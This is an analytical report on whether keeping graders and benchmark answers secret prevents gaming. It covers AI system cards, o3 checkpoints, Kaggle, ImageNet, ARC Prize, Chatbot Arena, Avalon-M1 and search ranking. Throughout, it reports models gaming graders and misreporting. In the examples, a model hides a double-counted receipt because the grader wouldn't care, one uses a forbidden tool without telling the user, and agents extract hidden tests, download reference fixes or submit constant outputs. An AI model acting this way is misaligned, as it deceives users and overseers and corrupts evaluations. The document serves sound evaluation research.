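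Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) examined whether awareness of a grader affects behaviour. This awareness was most common in programming tasks that Anthropic had already classed as at high risk of grader exploitation, and it increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with it, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following instructions. Its training reward also fell. This is fairly direct evidence that modelling a grader can raise a model's reward, although the affected habits mostly concerned how the model presented its work, not the work itself. Anthropic ran these experiments on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released.

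In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed the themes that the same kind of tool had found in transcripts flagged as worrying, mostly from an early version of the model. The first was treating a task as a graded test. In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and point out the overlap. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity included the thought that the grader probably wouldn't care, and the final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

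Awareness of a grader doesn't always lead to gaming. Anthropic also reviewed 350 transcripts from tests of cybersecurity and AI research skills. In 16 of them, Opus 5 found a way to score more points and decided not to use it, usually because it regarded doing so as gaming the test or against the spirit of the task.

### Whether secrecy encourages investigation

A model may score better if it can find out what a hidden grader checks. Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of the time with honest work and 90 per cent of the time once it has identified what the grader checks. Suppose also that one in ten searches for this information succeeds, and that the time spent searching lowers the pass rate by 1 point. Searching then gains 3 points on average and loses 1, so training will favour it. If searches never succeeded, they would only lower the pass rate, and training would discourage them. A grader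 whose rule can occasionally be discovered may therefore encourage more searching than one whose rule never can. Publishing the rule would remove the reason to search, but the model could start exploiting any flaws at once.

Models do try to find out how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues report that early and late o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of samples on the tests most likely to prompt this behavior. They also cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. After OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

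These studies do not show that secrecy caused the models to look for information they were not supposed to have. A fair test would train the same model twice, once with a published grader and once with a secret one, and compare how often each version looked for such information. None of the studies ran this test, and the experiments in which hiding tests cut cheating to nearly zero involved no training.

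A model can also guess what a grader rewards without searching. If the grader is hard enough to predict, the model's best guess may be that it rewards what the user wants, which would support the case for opacity. Manheim makes a similar argument about people who know the goal but not the metric. Anthropic's June experiments offer some support. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the three presentation habits became rarer, although awareness of a grader fell only modestly.

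But a model may base its best guess on graders it has encountered before. Without any special documents, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its training may have taught it to assume that graders check for finished work, though a simple habit of finishing tasks would produce the same result. If the assumption is the cause, keeping the grader secret would not make the model more honest, because nothing would correct the assumption.

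Models can also carry their guesses about a grader into situations without one. In ordinary use inside Anthropic, a late version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a tool its instructions had forbidden and did not tell the user. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested it was speculating about how a grader would see this, although it was not in training.

An evaluator can make the grader unpredictable rather than secret, so that models have no secret to look for. Helff and colleagues did this by renaming the trains in each puzzle before checking an answer.

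## Secret benchmarks and scoring rules in use

Organizers of competitions and benchmarks have long hidden test data, often with prize money or a company's reputation at stake. Some hidden tests stayed accurate through tens of thousands of submissions. Others lost much of their value, though usually not because somebody worked out the hidden data from the scores.

### Hidden tests that lasted

Kaggle doesn't tell entrants which test cases count towards the public leaderboard and which it keeps for the final ranking. If repeated scoring led entrants to overfit, choosing systems that did well only on the public cases, their public scores would be higher than their final scores.

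Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting. The most popular competition scored by simple accuracy received about 35,000 submissions and had about 249,000 public cases. Its public and private scores agreed closely, even among the best tenth of submissions. By the rough formula for wacky boosting, a single attacker with that many submissions could have gained about 9 points over guessing on two-way labels. A speech recognition competition received about 24,000 submissions with only 3,171 public cases, and its best submissions did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones.

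Among the four most popular accuracy competitions, the largest effect was in one about predicting insurance purchases, where the best submissions' public scores were about 1 point too high. A stricter statistical test found more small gaps than chance should produce. These gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, so repeated scoring probably had some effect.

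Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had large gaps between public and private scores, but all five had unusual tests. One had not divided its cases at random, another had only 90 public test cases, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum. Their averages describe typical entrants, however, and one successful attacker could easily go unnoticed in them. Whitehill's perfect public score in the cervical cancer competition came from one entry among 848.

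In *Kaggle Chronicles*, a later analysis of Kaggle's records, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) report that public and private scores differed on average by about 5 to 10 per cent of the range of public scores, which would be 2 to 4 points if public scores ran from 50 to 90. This measure ignores the direction of the difference, so it counts good and bad luck as well as overfitting.

Their most striking exceptions are competitions in which the private data came from a different period than the public data. In the M5 competition, which involved forecasting sales at Walmart stores, many top teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the five previous years, but they did not in June 2016, which decided the final ranking. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had avoided the multiplier rose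 by 1,000 to 5,000 places. In a competition run by the trading firm Optiver, the final ranking depended on share prices from after the submission deadline, so nobody could have leaked them. Public scores had become nearly perfect, but private scores improved only slightly.

Outside Kaggle, the best-known evidence comes from ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested models from the previous decade on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which looked like the result of years of tuning to the same images. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newer models held up slightly better. The relationship was roughly

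new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 70 per cent on the old images would therefore score about 57.5 on the new ones, and a model that scored 80 would score about 68.6. Each extra point on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones, when it should have been worth less than one if researchers had been tuning their models to the old images.

Recht and colleagues attribute most of the fall in models' scores to harder images. They had asked several paid workers whether each image showed the intended object. In their main test set, an average of 73 per cent of workers said yes. When they chose images for which the average was 85 per cent, the fall shrank to about 3 points, and at 93 per cent, models scored 2 points higher than on the original images. They can't rule out that tuning lowered every model's score on new images by a similar amount, since that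 would leave the ranking unchanged.

The ranking of models on ImageNet survived nearly a decade of reuse, and this result is often cited as evidence that held-out tests last. It isn't evidence that secrecy protects a test, because most researchers developed and tested their models on ImageNet's validation set, whose labels were public, so anyone could have trained on the answers.

### Why there was so little overfitting

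One explanation is that competing models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, whereas models of the same accuracy with unrelated errors would have agreed on 62 per cent.

Similar models tend to get the same test images right, so luck affects their scores in much the same way. Suppose two equally good models take a test of 50,000 images. If exactly one of them is right on 38 per cent of the images, luck will typically separate their scores by about 0.28 points. If that falls to 15 per cent, the typical difference is 0.17 points. Testing many similar models therefore gives researchers fewer chances to pick one that scored well by luck. Mania and colleagues calculate that, under standard theory, about 257,000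 models chosen in advance could take the ImageNet test and all their scores would probably be within 1 point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

Researchers' working habits may also limit overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that most models came from similar training methods applied to the same training data, so researchers may have tested only a few truly different models. Researchers also tend to build on a new result only when it clearly beats the previous best, which resembles Blum and Hardt's Ladder. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that making real progress in Kaggle's competitions was easier than overfitting substantially.

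These explanations depend on how the competitors behaved. Wacky boosting works because its random submissions do not resemble one another and because the attacker combines them in a way no ordinary researcher would have reason to. The good record of reused tests is therefore weak evidence of how they would fare against somebody looking for flaws. That record also does not cover flaws in the scoring rule, which affect public and private scores alike.

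Training a language model on a grader's scores falls in between. The process will reinforce an exploit that a researcher would have recognized as useless, even though it isn't designed to look for flaws.

### ARC Prize's private tasks

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet started in 2019 to test whether AI systems can learn new skills from a few examples. Each task shows pairs of coloured grids that follow a rule, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs competitions based on the benchmark, kept 100 tasks private for scoring.

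*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organizers' own report, acknowledges that ARC's 100 hidden tasks had not changed since 2019. Across four competitions, participants had received about 10,000 leaderboard scores on them. The report calls this a significant risk of overfitting, because each score could reveal a little about the tasks.

The leak would probably not have worked like Whitehill's attack. An answer counts only if every cell of the grid is correct, so random guesses almost never score and wacky boosting would have few lucky guesses to combine. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a slower route, in which teams change their programs, check whether the score rises, and gradually infer what kinds of puzzle the private set contains. The organizers describe this as a risk but don't estimate how much it had inflated scores. The test was also too small to be precise. By the formula for systems fixed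 in advance, even a single score on 100 tasks is reliable only to within about 14 points.

Keeping the tasks private also could not stop brute-force program search from solving many of them. This method tries large numbers of short programs until one fits a task's examples, and it succeeded without any prior access to the hidden tasks. In 2020 the best single entry solved 20 per cent of the private tasks, but 49 per cent were solved by at least one team, and all those teams used some form of brute-force search. The organizers concluded that a large part of the benchmark did not usefully measure progress towards general intelligence.

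For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the organizers separated feedback from final scoring. A *semi-private* set of 120 tasks provides scores during a competition, and a different private set of 120 tasks decides the result. The semi-private tasks could leak because they are also used to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers.

Early results on the new sets are mixed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that its developers tuned on the public tasks. It scored 76.1 per cent on those tasks and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private ones, but with so few tasks, the gap could be due to chance. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, reports that scores fall by 10 to 20 per cent from public to private sets, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers give both scores.

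The organizers came to think that the new private sets had a different problem. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe testing Google's Gemini 3 with a prompt that contained grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material.

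A model trained heavily on public tasks will also do well on private ones if the two are similar enough, even if nothing has leaked from the private set. Chollet and colleagues believe this was happening, whether or not developers intended it, but they couldn't measure how much it raised scores. Comparing public scores with private ones would not reveal the problem, because both would rise together.

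*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the next version, therefore makes the private part deliberately different from the public one. It replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder and involve many mechanics that the public ones lack. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games because a program that replays recorded human moves can get 100 per cent on them.

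A trial with outside researchers supports this choice. The researchers used three public games to build software meant to help language models play, and the organizers then tested it on other games. In a variant of one game, the software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent. In a different game, the model scored zero with or without it.

The designers also ran random players on the games for up to a million steps to check that they could not complete any level beyond the introductory one by luck. They limited the credit for finishing a level in surprisingly few moves, in case a system finds a shortcut they missed. These precautions would still work if every game became public.

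### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating. Nobody can memorize the questions in advance because visitors keep writing new ones, and nobody can write down exactly what voters like.

Some developers could still find out how voters would rate their models before publishing a result. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on the site and published only the strongest. The highest of many ratings tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If all 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had independent errors, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high on average. New votes after publication would gradually correct this error, but they would not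 remove a real advantage in appeal to voters, such as a friendlier tone, even if it had nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

Truong and colleagues also cite a 2025 critique by Singh and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the site showed leading companies' models to voters more often than open models and kept them available for longer. More votes mean more information about what voters prefer. The site's operators disputed the analysis, replying that they invited every developer to submit more models and that it was not unfair if some submitted more than others.

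Truong and colleagues see the public rating formula as part of the problem, because developers know exactly what to optimize. Hiding the formula would probably not help much, because a developer who can test 27 versions and receive a rating for each can pick the one voters prefer without knowing the formula. Requiring developers to publish all their trial results, or limiting how many versions they can test, would address this selection directly.

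### Hidden answers in a training run

People usually submit to a leaderboard a few times a day, but a training run can grade tens of thousands of attempts in that time. This puts far more optimization pressure on the hidden parts of the evaluation.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents. They used 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grader, and inspected the agents' work every one to three days. During training they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these repaired crashes or broken tasks rather than exploits, but 60 environments had been giving agents some form of the reference answer.

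The feedback often leaked information that was meant to be hidden. SWE-rebench V2, a widely used collection of programming tasks, kept its tests hidden, but whenever an agent failed, it listed each test's name and whether that test had passed. A test's name often describes what the test checks, though it doesn't give the required output. In other environments, the answers appeared in error messages or in data attached to a result. The repaired environments report only correctness, scores and counts.

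Agents often turned to another source when one was blocked. Some environments had left the correct fix in a software project's recorded history. After Zarov and colleagues removed later changes from the history, agents downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some tasks legitimately needed the internet, so the researchers then had to restrict which web pages the agents could reach.

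Changing the questions slightly did not always help either. In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They could see the test programs, so the grader used altered copies with different names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the originals and stored the results in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. When the researchers also changed the structure of the code, such as by adding redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6 per cent of the programs. Renaming had worked for Helff and colleagues' train puzzles because a list of the old names no longer answered the question, but here the agent could ignore the names because they did not affect the answer.

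Other exploits used no hidden information. One task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75 per cent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Keeping the test cases secret could not prevent this, because most of them had the same answer.

Zarov and colleagues' remedy for graders like this was to stop paying for constant answers. Suppose 93 of 100 cases are invalid and the program should reject them. A program that rejects everything is right 93 per cent of the time. If its score is instead

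share of valid cases accepted − share of invalid cases accepted,

it gets zero, and so does a program that accepts everything. The rule can be public. They recommend checking before training that empty, constant and do-nothing answers all score about zero, although they found many flaws only by watching what the agents did.

### Web search ranking

Search engines have kept the details of their ranking rules secret for decades. But website owners can change a page, wait, and see whether it moves up the results, which gives them almost unlimited feedback. An industry, search engine optimization, developed to do this. When owners learned that links from other sites improved a page's position, some built networks of sites solely to link to one another. Search engines responded by changing their rules and penalizing sites they caught.

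Secrecy may have made this gaming slower and more expensive, but it did not prevent it. Nobody can measure how much worse the results would have been with a published rule. The history suggests that a secret rule needs continual maintenance when it gives people constant feedback.

The table compares the main cases.

| Evaluation | Hidden from participants | Available to participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
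| Kaggle competitions | Labels, and which cases decide the final ranking | Scores on the public cases | Little overfitting in most competitions; larger gaps with small tests or data from another period |
| ImageNet validation set | Nothing | Images and labels | Ranking of models survived nearly a decade of reuse |
| First ARC private set | 100 tasks | About 10,000 scores by 2024 | Organizers saw a serious risk of overfitting and introduced larger, separate sets |
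| ARC-AGI-2 | Two sets of 120 tasks | Scores on one set, and similar public tasks | Organizers believe models benefited from training on public tasks |
| Chatbot Arena | Future questions and votes | Ratings from private trials | Meta reportedly tested 27 versions and published the strongest |
| Avalon-M1 training | Reference answers and some tests | Scores, error messages, files and sometimes the internet | 60 environments leaked answers, and agents often found new routes after a repair |
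| Web search | Details of the ranking rule | Every page's position | Continual gaming and continual changes to the rule |

### Proposals and their costs

Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design, which is similar to how the American SAT exam works. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions confidential but publishes descriptions of what the test covers and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US government also tests face recognition software on hidden images and publishes detailed results.

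Keeping test questions confidential is harder with AI systems than with students. A student remembers a few questions at most, but testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer, who could store them. Published questions are even more exposed. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming website and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones.

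Continually writing new questions may not be enough if they are the same kind as the old ones. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, a developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator instead picks tasks at random from a hidden list, the developer has to prepare for whatever might be on it, which can include important tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

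This protection weakens as the developer sees more of the tasks. Suppose the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter. In the model, the limit on how much society can lose from the developer's specialization grows in proportion to

m ÷ (m + N),

where m is the number of tasks the evaluator has revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. Revealing 100 tasks per round would make each score about three times less noisy, but the limit would reach the same point after only 10 rounds. An evaluator can escape this trade-off only by continuing to add kinds of task that the hidden list lacked. The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* reached a similar conclusion from experience.

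Like the economic models of opacity, this one describes a developer who plans ahead, not a training process that reinforces whatever scores well.

New kinds of task take work to write and check, and they make scores harder to compare from year to year, because a change may reflect the test and not the systems. Deliberately making the private tasks unlike the public ones also makes overfitting harder to detect. On Kaggle, a gap between public and private scores is a sign of overfitting because the two parts of the test are normally alike. On *ARC-AGI-3*, a gap could just mean that the private games are harder.

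Limiting submissions takes less effort, but the organizers have to know who is submitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organizers of a medical imaging competition who counted only each team's latest entry. The organizers later found several accounts with identical scores on many test cases, which independently trained models would almost never produce. They concluded that one group was probably behind the accounts and removed the duplicates. A group that varied its entries slightly would have been harder to catch.

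In a *sealed exam*, a kind of single-use test, entrants submit their finished systems before anyone outside the organizing body has seen the questions. The organizers run all the systems under the same conditions, then publish the questions and scoring code so that outsiders can check the results. Because the questions are no longer secret, the next exam needs new ones.

Cioppa and colleagues also describe *golden samples*, which an independent body never releases, even after scoring. They consider these the most trustworthy option for a government agency choosing between suppliers, because later models can't train on them. But other researchers can't reproduce the results, and the samples gradually lose their value if the agency keeps returning scores. Cioppa and colleagues suggest moving old golden samples into a competition and eventually publishing them, which requires continued funding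 for new ones.

Outsiders also have to trust the evaluator when a test is secret. Scale AI, for example, runs private leaderboards for language models and also sells training data to companies that build them. Truong and colleagues warn that its tests might resemble the data it sells, which would give its customers an advantage. Publishing the test design would not settle this, because outsiders would have to compare the questions themselves with the training data.

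Even an honest evaluator can make mistakes that only outsiders would notice. Recht and colleagues found that different ways of choosing correctly labelled images changed average accuracy by about 14 points. They could show this because they could inspect ImageNet's images and collection procedure. If the test had been fully hidden, only its organizers could have discovered the effect.
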